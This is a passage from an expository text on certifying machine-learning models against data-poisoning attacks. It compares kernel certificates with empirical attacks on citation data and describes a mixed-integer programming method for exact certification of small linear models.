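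The kernel certificates show how much this second assumption can matter. On the citation data, Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated how many predictions an attacker could change using the same flipped labels for every paper. Any single set of four flips left more than 40% of predictions unchanged, whereas no prediction was certified safe when the attacker could choose different flips for each paper. Both calculations are exact, so the difference comes from the attacker's freedom to choose new flips for each paper, not from weak attacks.

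There is also evidence that attacks are too weak, since metagradients did far more damage than gradient canceling when both had to use valid pixel values. A certificate may look less pessimistic when compared with a stronger attack. Both explanations account for part of the gap, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

An exact method can measure the gap directly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the poison, every training step and the final test in a single mixed-integer program. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also computes a proven limit on how well any attack could do. When an attack reaches that limit, it is optimal and the certificate is exact. Like abstract gradient training, the program covers only one seed.

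So far they have tested it only on linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. With 100 examples and a one-hour limit, the solver could prove an attack optimal only when it flipped at most five labels. The program is hard to solve because at every training step it multiplies unknown data by unknown weights that depend on all the earlier steps. This difficulty does not come from multiple minima, since training a linear model is convex.
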